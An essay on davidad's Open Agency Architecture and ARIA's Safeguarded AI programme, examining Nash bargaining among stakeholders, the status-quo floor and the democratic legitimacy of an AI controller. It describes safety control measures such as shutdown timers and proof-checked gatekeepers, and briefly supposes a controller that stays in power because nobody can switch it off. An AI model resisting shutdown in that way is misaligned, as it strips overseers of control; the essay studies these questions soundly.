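# Who bargains over an AI system's goals: stakeholder selection, representation and legitimacy

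## How bargaining among stakeholders would direct an AI system

Bargaining among stakeholders is a proposed method for deciding what a very capable AI system should do. Because people disagree, it collects a separate statement of goals from each of several parties, rather than relying on a single source such as the system's developer, its user, or a theory of what humanity as a whole wants. It then computes how well each possible course of action would serve each party and selects one using a mathematical rule for dividing gains. Some versions also guarantee that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been without the system.

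The *controller* is the AI policy that people finally deploy, the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. A *stakeholder* is any person or group with something to gain or lose from the controller. A *party* is a stakeholder included in the bargaining, so that its goals enter the calculation. Most people on Earth would be stakeholders in a powerful enough controller, but many might never be parties.

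The most developed design of this kind comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad. It began as a blog post, and an altered version became a research programme of ARIA, a British government funding agency.

### The Open Agency Architecture

In December 2022, davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed a way to build an AI system meant to end the period of acute risk from AI without creating catastrophic risks of its own. The proposal divides the jobs that a single trained model would otherwise do among separate parts. One part learns how the world works and what people want from it, another makes plans, and another acts.

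The first step is to build a world model, a formal mathematical description of the relevant parts of the world. AI services that davidad calls modellers draft it, and people check the draft piece by piece, much as programmers review one another's code. The model predicts what would follow from an action but contains no rating of whether the result is good. Where science leaves the probabilities uncertain, the model includes a range of probability distributions, and later safety checks must succeed under the least favourable one. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that davidad proofread, reports his belief that the model would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

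Each stakeholder then states its goals in the language of that model. A second group of AI services, the elicitors, helps people turn ordinary wishes into formal ones. Some elicitors search for futures that satisfy everything a person has written down but that the person would hate, which exposes gaps in the list. Kolly and Segerie explain that most of the entries would be prohibitions, such as not raising anybody's probability of dying. davidad aimed for something narrower than the whole of human values. In the comments under his post, he described a formal property that limits the worst outcomes and secures a minimum of good ones. His example of the minimum was that everyone keeps enough resources for at least their previous standard of living.

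Once the world model and the goals are specified, the planning stage trains candidate policies by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error inside the simulated world. The training runs weight the stakeholders' goals in many different ways. With three parties, for example, one run might count the first party's goals for half of the score and the others' for a quarter each, and the next run might shift the weights. Each run produces a policy, which receives a separate score for how well each party does under it. Alongside the training, a verified simulator searches for ways a policy could go wrong, and a proof-checking procedure bounds the probability that it breaks the safety conditions.

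A program called the bargaining solver then chooses among the candidate policies. It calculates each policy's utility to each stakeholder and picks a bargain that is *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other available policy would make one stakeholder better off without making another worse off. The solver may also choose a lottery between policies, using random numbers from a public source that anyone can verify. People have supplied their goals beforehand, so the solver computes the bargain without any negotiation between them at this stage.

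The stakeholders then receive reports on the chosen policy and on what would probably happen without it. They decide whether to deploy it by some collective procedure, perhaps a weighted majority vote. If they approve the policy, it becomes the controller. It works at a high level of abstraction and assigns concrete tasks to narrower policies, each with a short time limit.

The controller also has a time limit. In 2022 davidad suggested that the founding coalition might set it at some number of decades. Four months later, Kolly and Segerie gave a week as an example for the top-level policy and a minute for the narrow ones. davidad's follow-up of August 2023, *A list of core AI safety problems*, describes the limit as a shutdown timer. The function that scores a policy during training ignores everything that happens after the timer expires, so a policy gains no score by outlasting it. The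 stakeholders can then change course and run the process again. Anyone whose goals the first bargain served badly would wait far longer for that chance if the limit were several decades rather than a week.

The architecture covers proofs in much more detail than the choice of stakeholders. Kolly and Segerie note that it leaves undecided whether the stakeholders would be countries, religions, companies or generations, who would speak for them, how much weight each would carry, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. davidad accepts this point in a reply that they print. He argues that decision-makers would be more willing to join a coalition if they expected a result better for everyone than the status quo, but adds that the plan still needs a substantive account of who gets high bargaining power, giving citizens' assemblies and elected representatives as examples.

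### The Nash bargaining solution

Many policies can be Pareto-optimal at once. A policy that gives one party the entire benefit is usually Pareto-optimal, because any change would make that party worse off. The solver therefore needs a further rule to choose among these policies. The 2022 draft did not name one, but the 2023 list named the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950.

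Number the parties from 1 to $n$. For a given policy, $u_i$ is the utility of party $i$, a number that measures how good the outcome is by that party's own standards. The *disagreement point* is the outcome from which the rule measures gains, traditionally whatever happens if the parties fail to agree, and $d_i$ is party $i$'s utility there. The difference $u_i - d_i$ is what party $i$ gains from the bargain. Among all feasible outcomes that leave every party with at least $d_i$, the Nash solution is the one that maximises the product of the gains:

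$$(u_1 - d_1) \times (u_2 - d_2) \times \cdots \times (u_n - d_n)$$

If one party gains nothing, the product of the parties' gains is zero, even though their sum may be large. The product grows fastest when the smallest gains are raised, so maximizing it favours balanced gains without requiring equal ones.

A deeper argument for the Nash solution is that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions together (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. Parties in identical positions must receive identical gains. Removing options that were not chosen must not change the outcome. And the outcome must not depend on the units used to measure anyone's utility. If C multiplies all its utilities by ten, every possible product grows tenfold and the same outcome still has the largest product, so C cannot obtain more by claiming to feel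 everything more strongly. The theorem requires a feasible set without gaps or dents (technically, a compact and convex set). The solver's lotteries are useful here because mixing two policies at random fills in the outcomes between them.

The same three groups will serve as an example throughout. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, group A would hold 60 units of resources, B would hold 30 and C would hold 10. The controller can raise the total from 100 to 160, a *surplus* of 60. In this example, the controller can divide the surplus in any way without loss, and each group's utility is the number of units it holds. The disagreement point is the original division of 60, 30 and 10.

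The three gains must then add up to 60, and their product is largest when they are equal (20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000). Gains of 30, 20 and 10 would give a product of 6,000. Dividing the surplus in proportion to what the groups already hold would give gains of 36, 18 and 6, with a product of 3,888. So each group gains 20, and the final holdings are 80 for A, 50 for B and 30 for C.

The drawback of the rule's independence from units is that it can give less to an agent who is averse to risk. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of two agents dividing a pie, one risk-neutral and one risk-averse. The first agent's utility is its share of the pie, the second's is the square root of its share, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The Nash solution gives the risk-neutral agent two thirds. The risk-averse agent's utility rises steeply at first and then flattens, so the formula gives it a smaller share.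 Real utilities are seldom straight lines, as all three are in the example of A, B and C, where this effect does not arise.

### The random dictator and the floor

The choice of disagreement point determines who has gained from a bargain and by how much, and davidad proposed an unusual one. The last of the thirteen problems in *A list of core AI safety problems* is an ethical one. He wrote that any plan to end the acute risk period should come as close as possible to a fair *Pareto improvement* for all citizens, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. He also had a practical reason, because engineers and governments have to be able to work together without hiding their goals. His solution was to accept differing world models and goals from all stakeholders and search for a Nash bargain "with respect to the random dictator policy".

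Under the random dictator rule from voting theory, a lottery picks one party, each with the same chance, and the winner's favourite option takes effect. Here the lottery is hypothetical and serves as the disagreement point, so $d_i$ is party $i$'s expected utility from the lottery. This choice is attractive because every party starts with an equal chance of getting its way, however rich or strong it may be outside the negotiation.

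Under the proposal, the dictator chooses only among Pareto improvements over a world with no superintelligence, so it cannot choose an option that leaves its enemies worse off than they would be in that world. davidad explained this in reply to a commenter who had read the proposal as letting the dictator do anything. The commenter argued that such a dictator might use a superintelligent system to torment people, and that the potential victims would concede almost anything in the bargaining to avoid that risk.

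The clarification brings in a second reference point, which is easy to confuse with the disagreement point. A *baseline* is the state of affairs against which "worse off" is measured, and the *status-quo floor* is the requirement that no protected stakeholder falls below it. Write $b_i$ for party $i$'s utility in the baseline. The floor removes every policy under which some protected party would get less than $b_i$. From the policies that remain, each party $j$ has a favourite, and $u_i^{(j)}$ is what party $i$ would get under party $j$'s favourite. The disagreement point is the average over all possible dictators:

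$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\left(u_i^{(1)} + u_i^{(2)} + \cdots + u_i^{(n)}\right)$$

Every term in the average is at least the floor $b_i$, so $d_i$ can never be lower than $b_i$ and will often be higher. The disagreement point determines how the gains are shared within the set of outcomes that the floor permits.

In the running example a dictator takes the whole surplus for itself and leaves the other two groups exactly at the baseline.

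| Outcome | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| A is dictator | 120 | 30 | 10 | 160 |
| B is dictator | 60 | 90 | 10 | 160 |
| C is dictator | 60 | 30 | 70 | 160 |
| Average over the three dictators | 80 | 50 | 30 | 160 |
| Nash bargain measured from the baseline | 80 | 50 | 30 | 160 |

The lottery's expected result is the same as the Nash bargain measured from the baseline. It already uses all 160 units, so another round of bargaining cannot improve on it, and the solver delivers 80, 50 and 30 for certain.

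Bargaining can improve on the random dictator lottery if each group values its share of the surplus at the square root of the units it receives. The lottery gives each group a one-in-three chance of receiving all 60 units, for an expected utility of √60/3, or about 2.6. Receiving 20 units for certain gives a utility of √20, or about 4.5. All three groups therefore prefer the certain split, and a Nash bargain with the lottery as its disagreement point selects it.

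The two reference points can also lead to different divisions. If utilities are again linear but C can use at most 15 extra units, the Nash bargain measured from the baseline gives C 15 extra units and A and B 22.5 each. Under the random dictator, A or B would take all 60, whereas C would take 15 and leave 45 for the others. If A and B split that remainder equally, the expected gains are 27.5 each for A and B and only 5 for C. These gains again exhaust the surplus, so they are the final bargain, and C ends with 15 units in total instead of 25. The floor is the same in both calculations, and C gets less under the random dictator because a group with modest wants gains little from its turn as dictator.

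The floor severely restricts the controller. The controller may not take 5 units from C, even if that would create 100 for A and B, unless C gets at least 5 units back in some form that C values. No majority, however large, can approve the loss on C's behalf.

In davidad's version, the list only requires plans to be "as close as possible" to a fair Pareto improvement, which is weaker than a strict floor. Only the reply in the comments makes the improvement a requirement for every option. The baseline is also a forecast, because once the controller is running, nobody can observe how the world would have gone without superintelligence. A different forecast would set a different floor.

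The 2023 list also uses the status quo for a purpose separate from the floor. To discourage plans in which an AI system seizes control of far more than its task requires, davidad wanted the scoring function to penalise any divergence from the course the world would take if no powerful AI system acted. The penalty applies even to welcome changes, so a controller could incur a heavy penalty while fully satisfying the floor, which concerns only losses to protected stakeholders.

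### From the blog post to the ARIA programme

davidad never presented the architecture as ready to build. In the discussion of his 2023 list he called it a research agenda and put the chance that it would work in time at about 30%. The roadmap in Kolly and Segerie had AI laboratories committing to it by 2028 at the latest and an international consortium building it by 2029, with a worked-out bargaining mechanism among the things needed before the laboratories signed up.

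In March 2024 he added a note to the original post calling it largely outdated. Its successor was Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which he had joined as a programme director. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), set a nearer-term goal than building a controller for the world. Researchers would build a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that allows an autonomous AI system to run an electricity grid or a supply chain only within mathematically proven limits. Success in these narrow domains was meant to persuade governments and companies that they could agree to use the most powerful AI only in this way.

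Bargaining remained as part of a strand called TA1.4, "sociotechnical integration". The thesis gave the strand three tasks: to develop ways for diverse groups to deliberate about acceptable risks, to suggest bargaining solutions, and to make go/no-go decisions about deployment. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months, starting in March 2025. It listed as an open problem which bargaining solution or voting mechanism could best handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance for risk, so the Nash bargain from the 2023 list was now one candidate among several.

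ARIA funded six teams, listed on its *Safeguarded AI* page. Markus Brill's project at the University of Warwick is the closest to the bargaining solver. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions, to aggregate safety preferences. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a project on specifications produced by public deliberation. The other four projects concern AI that follows the law, formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, and ways to verify an AI system's safety without exposing private information.

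The programme around them then changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), davidad said he had stopped the machine-learning strand, just before applications closed, because he now expected many of the capabilities it was meant to develop to arrive without ARIA's help. Every leading model of the previous year had exceeded his expectations. ARIA later dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications such as energy networks and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before its launch, succeeded davidad as director, and he became its technical advisor.

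Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, published in May 2026, moves the £18 million meant for machine learning into software tools for writing and checking proofs. One reason she gives is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. davidad's 2023 list had assumed that governments would negotiate the objectives of any world-changing deployment among themselves, and the programme no longer plans around such an agreement.

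By late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page described two areas of work, tooling and applications. It also listed eight new projects, worth £22 million, that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The programme is due to end in late 2027. None of this work amounts to building the controller proposed in 2022, whose parties would have bargained over the world's future.

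TA1.4 remains in the plan on a small scale. Ammann still lists "quantitative bargaining solutions" among the strand's topics and adds the harder case where the solver has only partial information about what people want. The strand's call for proposals has closed, and the 18 months it allowed would have ended around September 2026. That month, ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed the strand under tooling, but the funding open to new applicants was for cybersecurity. The 2024 call also promised a £1 million second phase to evaluate the effects of Safeguarded AI systems on society, with applications expected to open around the end of 2026.

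## What legitimacy means and why bargaining is said to provide it

A controller like the one davidad proposed would make decisions for people who never asked for it. It might prevent a company from training a dangerous model, or direct resources to one region instead of another. The bargaining solver can find a policy that benefits every party, but this doesn't settle what gives anyone the right to carry it out.

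*Normative legitimacy* is the right to make and apply a decision for others. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a paper on automated decision systems, illustrates it with the question of why Magistrate Smith may set bail conditions and Joe may not. Joe lacks that right, even if he is wiser than Smith, because he does not hold the office.

Philosophers disagree about what this right consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) describes two main views. John Rawls holds that legitimacy justifies coercion, while Joseph Raz holds that it belongs to authorities that can change what people have reason to do, as a teacher gives students a reason to do homework by assigning it.

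Rawls's view suits a controller better, because most AI systems constrain people without giving them orders. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, give the example of a self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed, which constrains the passenger without commanding them to slow down. They add that the coercer is whoever chose the constraints, and that the AI is only the means. So those who choose the controller's goals and deploy it need the right to coerce.

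In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks three questions about any power: what ends it serves, how its holders use it, and who they are. Good ends do not settle the other two questions. Those who hold power over high-stakes matters must also act within limits, follow rules that people know in advance, and be open to challenge and replacement. They also need authorisation from the people they govern, who can withdraw it. Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives someone the right to rule. He reserves "legitimacy" for how people use power and calls the right to hold it "authority", but normative legitimacy as defined here covers both.

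### Acceptance, justice, stability and efficiency

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" for people's belief that a ruler has the right to rule, which he traced to tradition, to the charisma of leaders or to trust in the law. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also uses the word for recognition by an audience. Legitimacy in this descriptive sense helps to predict whether people will obey, but people can believe that a ruler has a right which the ruler lacks. For example, if a company forged the record of a public vote in favour of its controller and nobody found out, the public would fully accept the company even though it had no right to deploy the controller.

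Legitimacy also differs from justice. An elected parliament that follows every proper procedure has the right to set a tax, even if the tax is unjust. Rawls allowed for such cases because he thought legitimacy demanded less than justice, though he held that just institutions are always legitimate. Philip Pettit rejects this last claim, arguing that a state is illegitimate if it imposes a just social order in an inappropriate way. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, points out that majorities have historically endorsed discriminatory norms, so a sound procedure does not guarantee a good result.

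A regime can be stable without being legitimate. Suppose army officers overthrow an elected government in its first month and then rule for forty years. Their regime is stable, but the government they overthrew was the one with the right to rule. Similarly, an AI controller might be very stable simply because nobody can switch it off. Thomas Hobbes would have disagreed about the officers, since he thought that a sovereign who wins obedience by threats is as legitimate as one whom people appoint by agreement, so long as it protects them. Bernard Williams argued that a state must provide security but must also justify how it does so.

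For bargaining, the most important contrast is between legitimacy and efficiency. In the running example, groups A, B and C start with 60, 30 and 10 units, and the Nash bargain takes them to 80, 50 and 30. Suppose that A builds the controller in secret, calculates the same division and imposes it. The outcome is efficient, and every group gains 20 units, as it would after a real bargain. But A has decided for B and C without any right to do so. Lazar accepts that a person who receives a well-justified decision may have no complaint about it, even if the decision-maker lacked authority. But the wider community does have a complaint, because it has lost its say over who holds power.

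Utilitarians would judge the case differently. Jeremy Bentham tied legitimacy to whether a law makes citizens happier, and A's imposed division meets that standard. Rawls and Jeremy Waldron objected that this reasoning offers nothing to the people who lose out. A strict status-quo floor weakens their objection, since no protected stakeholder ends up worse off than the baseline, but B and C can still complain that they had no say.

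### Who decides at present

AI laboratories now write the policies their models learn to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried public deliberation about values, but *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) found that neither had fully incorporated the results into its models. Lazar's *Lecture I* (2024) asks on what basis the laboratories could consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology at all.

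The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that companies lack authorisation from the people their rules bind. In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction* (2023), they compare the European Union's AI Act with Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI. The principles behind them look much alike, and Microsoft's rules may turn out to have more influence, but only the AI Act has what they call a chain of legitimacy. EU citizens authorise institutions, which delegate powers to other bodies, so the rules trace back to the people they bind. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they accept that companies may strengthen transparency and accountability, but argue that companies lack the kind of authority needed to make AI governance democratic.

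ARIA has a chain of this sort, because an Act of Parliament created it and a government department sponsors it. But the chain leads back to British voters, whereas the controller in davidad's 2022 design would have affected the whole world. Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, treat AI governance as global and hold that its legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. National authorisation could supply only part of that minimum.

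Steingrüber and Baum explain why a developer still needs authorisation even if it claims to give an AI system the right values. Proof that a set of values was correct would justify imposing them, but reasonable people disagree about values, about whether there is one correct answer, and about how anybody would find it. Steingrüber and Baum call the resulting lack of justification a "justificatory gap". Democratic approaches try to fill it with a political justification: the constraints are acceptable because the people under them had a say in choosing them.

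If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of its built-in values, its user can switch to another assistant or go to a shop. Steingrüber and Baum argue that nobody is coerced as long as such alternatives are easy to use, and they suggest preventing AI monopolies as a partial substitute for democratic control. A controller meant to end the period of acute risk from AI could hardly leave people free to run a rival system with whatever goals they chose, so it needs a political justification far more than a shopping assistant does.

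### What proponents claim

Davidad's annex to the 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie makes the political case most fully. He argues that a result "better for everyone than the status quo" would persuade decision-makers to join a coalition instead of racing each other. He also thinks the plan would give people something to aim for beyond avoiding a disaster, and would let advocates of regulation appeal to "fairness" or the public benefit as well as to safety.

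The argument about joining holds only if, as davidad himself says, decision-makers believe they face a real chance of existential catastrophe even if they win the race. In the running example, if A is sure to win and to take the whole surplus safely, it can expect 120 units and has no reason to settle for 80. If there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, racing is worth only 72 units to A on average, and the bargain is better. The break-even point is a one-in-three chance of catastrophe.

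"Status quo" in this passage means the race, with its risk of catastrophe. The floor in davidad's later list is instead defined relative to a world without superintelligence. Someone could be better off than in the race and still fall below that floor, so a plan that attracts decision-makers might not protect everyone else.

The governance part of the annex is mainly about acceptance. It gives reasons why powerful people would join and why the public might approve, but both groups could accept a controller that nobody had the right to deploy. Davidad makes the moral claim more clearly in *A list of core AI safety problems*, where he treats a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens as an ethical aim in its own right. His caveat that advocates must say "something substantive about who gets to be high-bargaining-power stakeholders" also goes beyond acceptance, since his examples, citizens'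 assemblies and elected representatives, have some claim to speak for others. The term "high-bargaining-power" also implies that some stakeholders would have more bargaining power than others.

ARIA's October 2024 call for proposals is more explicit about legitimacy. In it, ARIA asks for Safeguarded AI to be governed in "societally beneficial and legitimate ways, through public, representative input", which treats benefit and legitimacy as separate requirements. On this point it cites, among other works, Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024), which holds that power must serve justified ends, follow proper procedures and rest with the right people. ARIA names representation, accountability and explanation as sources of legitimacy, and lists bargaining solutions under a separate research problem. It thus presents bargaining as one part of legitimate governance, without claiming that it would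 be sufficient.

Many proposals for ending the acute risk period involve a "pivotal act", a drastic step that removes the danger. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation of davidad's plan later reviewed it and thought the plan could end this period in a "somewhat ethical/democratic way" compared with other proposals. That is a low bar, since the obvious alternative is for whoever builds the first sufficiently powerful system to act alone.

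### The argument in five premises

Neither davidad's annex nor ARIA's call sets out a full argument from bargaining to legitimacy. The strongest version needs two more terms. *Standing* is the entitlement to have one's interests or views counted, and a *representative* is someone who bargains on behalf of others. The argument then runs:

1. Everyone with standing either has a seat in the bargaining or has the protection of the floor.
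2. Those who bargain speak for the people they represent.
3. The baseline is a morally acceptable starting point.
4. The bargain divides the gains fairly.
5. The parties can approve, reject and revise the result.

Therefore, the controller is legitimate.

Each premise rules out a failure that the other four would allow. Premise 1 fails if A, B and C reach a perfect agreement that diverts a river away from a fourth group, which has neither a seat nor protection. Premise 2 fails if a mining company has bought C's seat, because the bargain may then suit the company and harm C's members. Premise 3 fails if 20 of A's 60 units are land it seized from C the year before, because the bargain then treats stolen land as A's to keep. Premise 4 fails if A gets 58 units of the surplus and the others get one each, even though everybody gains. Without premise 5, A could impose a fair division in secret,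 as in the earlier example.

The argument draws on several theories of legitimacy. Premises 1 and 2 reflect the democratic idea that people bound by a decision should take part in it, directly or through a chain of representatives. Premise 5 comes from the tradition of John Locke, who held that nobody could come under another's political power without consent. Premise 4 adds a condition on the outcome, which a pure proceduralist would leave out because they think a fair procedure is enough. But David Estlund has objected that a coin flip is also a fair procedure, which suggests that legitimacy requires more than fairness between the participants.

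Some philosophers would reject the conclusion even if all five premises were true. A. John Simmons argues that showing an institution is morally better than its absence justifies having it, but that it has the right to rule a person only if that person has actually consented. A representative's vote is not the consent of each person represented, so by his standard the controller would have legitimacy only for those who had personally agreed to it. The usual reply, dating back to David Hume, is that hardly any state has ever met this standard. The five-premise argument therefore needs a less demanding theory, on which fair participation can bind people who disagree.

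Erman and Furendal raise a problem about who sets the agenda. They accept that a parliament might delegate limited tasks to an AI system, as it does to a public agency. But they deny that AI could be the original source of political authority, even if it made better decisions, because people should decide their common aims together. They consider the objection that people could authorise an AI system in advance, as they authorise members of parliament, and reply that this assumes somebody has already set the agenda. In davidad's plan, as Kolly and Segerie describe it, an AI recommendation system would choose which moral requirement to formalise next and help stakeholders decide which world-changing process to pursue. Each stakeholder would then state its goals independently, and a vote on the finished policy would come late in the process. Public deliberation before the bargaining, of the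 kind ARIA's call asks for, would partly address this problem.

Premise 5 also requires people to understand what they are approving. Lazar holds that a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether those in power have the authority to use it and are using it properly. He imagines a town that appoints a hundred litter constables by a secret computerised lottery and keeps no record. The constables cannot prove their appointment, so the attempt to give them authority fails. The Open Agency Architecture offers formal proofs instead of secrecy, but few people could read them. Kolly and Segerie report an estimate that only three people in the world fully understood the mathematics behind its treatment of uncertainty. Lazar's account does not require citizens to follow every proof, but somebody would have to explain in ordinary language what the proofs guarantee and assume.

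### What the mathematics supplies

The Nash solution guarantees Pareto efficiency and symmetry between parties in identical positions, and both properties are relevant to premise 4. The solver can also enforce the floor once it has the figures. The rest of the argument comes from outside the calculation.

| Premise | Supplied by the mathematics | Needed as input |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Inclusion or protection | A check that no listed stakeholder is predicted to fall below the floor | The lists of parties and protected stakeholders |
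| 2. Representation | Nothing | Representatives, and goals that match what their people want |
| 3. Acceptable baseline | Nothing | A forecast, and a moral judgment about the starting point |
| 4. Fair division | Pareto efficiency and symmetry | Utilities, the disagreement point and any unequal weights |
| 5. Approval and revision | Predictions of how each policy would affect the parties | A voting rule, and the power to stop the controller |

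The stolen land example shows how much the outcome depends on these inputs. If A keeps the land, the baseline is 60, 30 and 10, and the bargain ends at 80, 50 and 30. If A first returns the 20 units to C, the baseline is 40, 30 and 30, and the bargain ends at 60, 50 and 50. Both results are Pareto-efficient and give every group 20 units of the surplus. The Nash formula cannot determine which baseline is right.

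Symmetry, the rule that treats parties in identical positions alike, is itself a moral assumption. Steingrüber and Baum describe a bootstrapping problem for democratic procedures: the rules meant to justify the outcome, such as equal votes, need justification too, and some of the people affected may reasonably reject them. Symmetry has the same problem, since a country of a billion people could reasonably object to counting as the equal of a country of one million.

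They also warn that people who disagree deeply may agree on too little to regulate an AI system effectively. davidad's plan partly avoids this by asking mainly for prohibitions that most people share, such as not raising anyone's probability of dying. But Kolly and Segerie note that some of the goals would describe the world-changing process that the controller is meant to carry out. People who agree that nobody should die may still disagree about whether the controller may shut down a country's data centres.

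Kolly and Segerie pointed out most of these gaps in 2023. They described the plan as substituting a political bargain for a solution to "outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right goals. They listed as open questions who the stakeholders are, how they are represented and weighted, and how to measure their gains and losses.

The question of who the stakeholders are corresponds to premise 1, and the question of representation corresponds to premise 2. The questions of weights and measurement both affect premise 4, since a division can look fair only because somebody has undercounted one party's losses. Measuring losses requires a baseline, and even an accurate baseline may include the results of a theft. Complete answers to all four questions would not show that the starting point was acceptable, or that the parties were free to refuse the result.

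## Who is entitled to bargain and who decides

Before a bargaining solver can run, somebody has to draw up one list of the parties and another of the stakeholders whom the status-quo floor protects. The people concerned cannot settle these lists by democratic vote, because nobody can hold that vote without already knowing who those people are.

Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Miller (2020) explains in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that a democracy needs a rule about who may take part before it can make decisions. If another democratic body chooses the rule, that body needs a rule about its own members, and so on without end. The political scientist Robert Dahl complained in 1970 that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question. Frederick Whelan concluded in his pioneering 1983 article that democratic procedures cannot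 settle it, because a group's membership must be defined before the group can vote on it.

The problem is also practical. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, gives the example of a referendum about Northern Ireland. An old-style Unionist thinks the whole United Kingdom should vote, while an Irish nationalist regards those boundaries as arbitrary. Both may be dedicated democrats, so their commitment to democracy doesn't settle whose votes should count.

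Designers of AI systems face the same difficulty. Seth Baum (2020), who is not Steingrüber's co-author, examined proposals for AI that acts on the aggregate views of society. He found that its designers must decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify those views (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). They must make these decisions at the start because society has no single aggregate view for an AI to discover. In davidad's architecture, the elicitors handle measurement and the bargaining solver handles aggregation, but no component handles standing.

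Deciding early who has standing also gives people something to manipulate. Baum warns in a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, that people could bias an AI that follows society's aggregate values by changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or even genocide. Changing a list of bargaining parties would be far easier than changing a population.

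*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) considers whose judgments developers should use to train language models. It starts by assuming a "stakeholder population" of everyone the system will affect, then discusses how to consult a smaller group on that population's behalf. Developers have often recruited such groups through online labour platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, which were not designed to represent anybody. The paper's proposals for better sampling are useful, but it assumes from the start that everyone affected is entitled to a say, which many theorists dispute.

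### Affected, coerced or with the most at stake

The assumption is a version of the all-affected principle, the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Two kinds of case make it attractive. Before the twentieth century, parliaments passed laws that deeply affected women, who had no vote. A state may also build a nuclear power station just inside its border, where an accident would harm people in the next country.

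Limiting the group to the people affected is difficult because who is affected depends on what the group decides. Suppose a controller can route a power line through either of two valleys. If only people affected by the line may take part, residents of the northern valley belong to the group only if the line goes north. But the group has to exist before anyone chooses the route, and its membership may determine that choice.

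The political theorist Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the all-affected principle must cover everyone a decision might possibly affect. If applied consistently, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but argues that the principle then fails at its original task of drawing boundaries between decision-making groups.

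Miller adds that an interest in a decision is often a poor reason to let someone make it. Job candidates have a lot at stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. They have a right to fair consideration, which the committee can give them without making them members.

The main rival is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say to everyone subject to a body's binding decisions. Abizadeh (2008), in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion*, defends a version based on coercion. He argues that coercion always needs justification because it puts one person under the will of another. Even slaves whose master leaves them plenty of good options are still under the master's will. Democratic theory requires those who exercise coercive power to justify it to everyone they coerce, through a process those people can take part in. Border controls coerce foreigners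 as well as citizens, so a state cannot justify them to its citizens alone. Abizadeh concludes that the democratic public has no fixed boundary in principle.

Miller also prefers a test based on subjection rather than mere effects, but he defines subjection more narrowly. Goodin argued in 2016 that the all-subjected principle would enfranchise huge numbers of foreigners, because many states claim the power to punish terrorism or drug trafficking by anyone anywhere. Miller replies that a law does not subject people abroad in the relevant sense just because it might apply to them. He thinks subjection has to shape a person's life, opening some options and closing others, as the laws of one's own country do.

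Both principles determine who gets a say, but not how much of a say each person gets. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose making power proportional to people's stakes, so that a person with no stake gets no power. They measure stakes by human flourishing rather than by money or strength of feeling. On this view, equal votes are appropriate when stakes are roughly equal, as in a general election, but not when a majority with little to lose can impose a heavy loss on a minority.

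They support the proposal with a theorem about voting between two options, $x$ and $y$. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$ fares under option $x$. The function $f$ converts this into a score that rises more slowly as a person becomes better off, so that a gain for a badly-off person counts for more. Each person's vote has the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the votes for $x$ add up to the total score its supporters would gain by choosing $x$ over $y$, and the votes for $y$ add up to the total score $y$'s supporters would lose under $x$. Option $x$ therefore wins exactly when it has the higher total score.

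In the running example, suppose A and B reject the bargain of 80, 50 and 30 and propose taking everything C owns, which would leave the groups with 95, 65 and 0. With one vote per group, A and B win two to one. If votes are weighted by stakes and $f$ is the square root, A's vote has a weight of 0.8, B's has 1.0 and C's has 5.5, so C defeats the proposal. But if the vote is between the proposal and the original division of 60, 30 and 10, A and B have a combined weight of 4.6 against C's 3.2, and C loses everything. Weighting votes by stakes therefore doesn't always protect C, so it cannot replace the floor.

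Measuring people's stakes in a controller's decisions would be difficult. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote on a decision should depend only on how much that decision affects them. A controller makes many decisions, so people would need either new weights for each one or a single estimate of their stake in the whole policy. Weighting by stakes also requires comparisons between people, which the Nash solution avoids, so every group would have a reason to exaggerate its stake.

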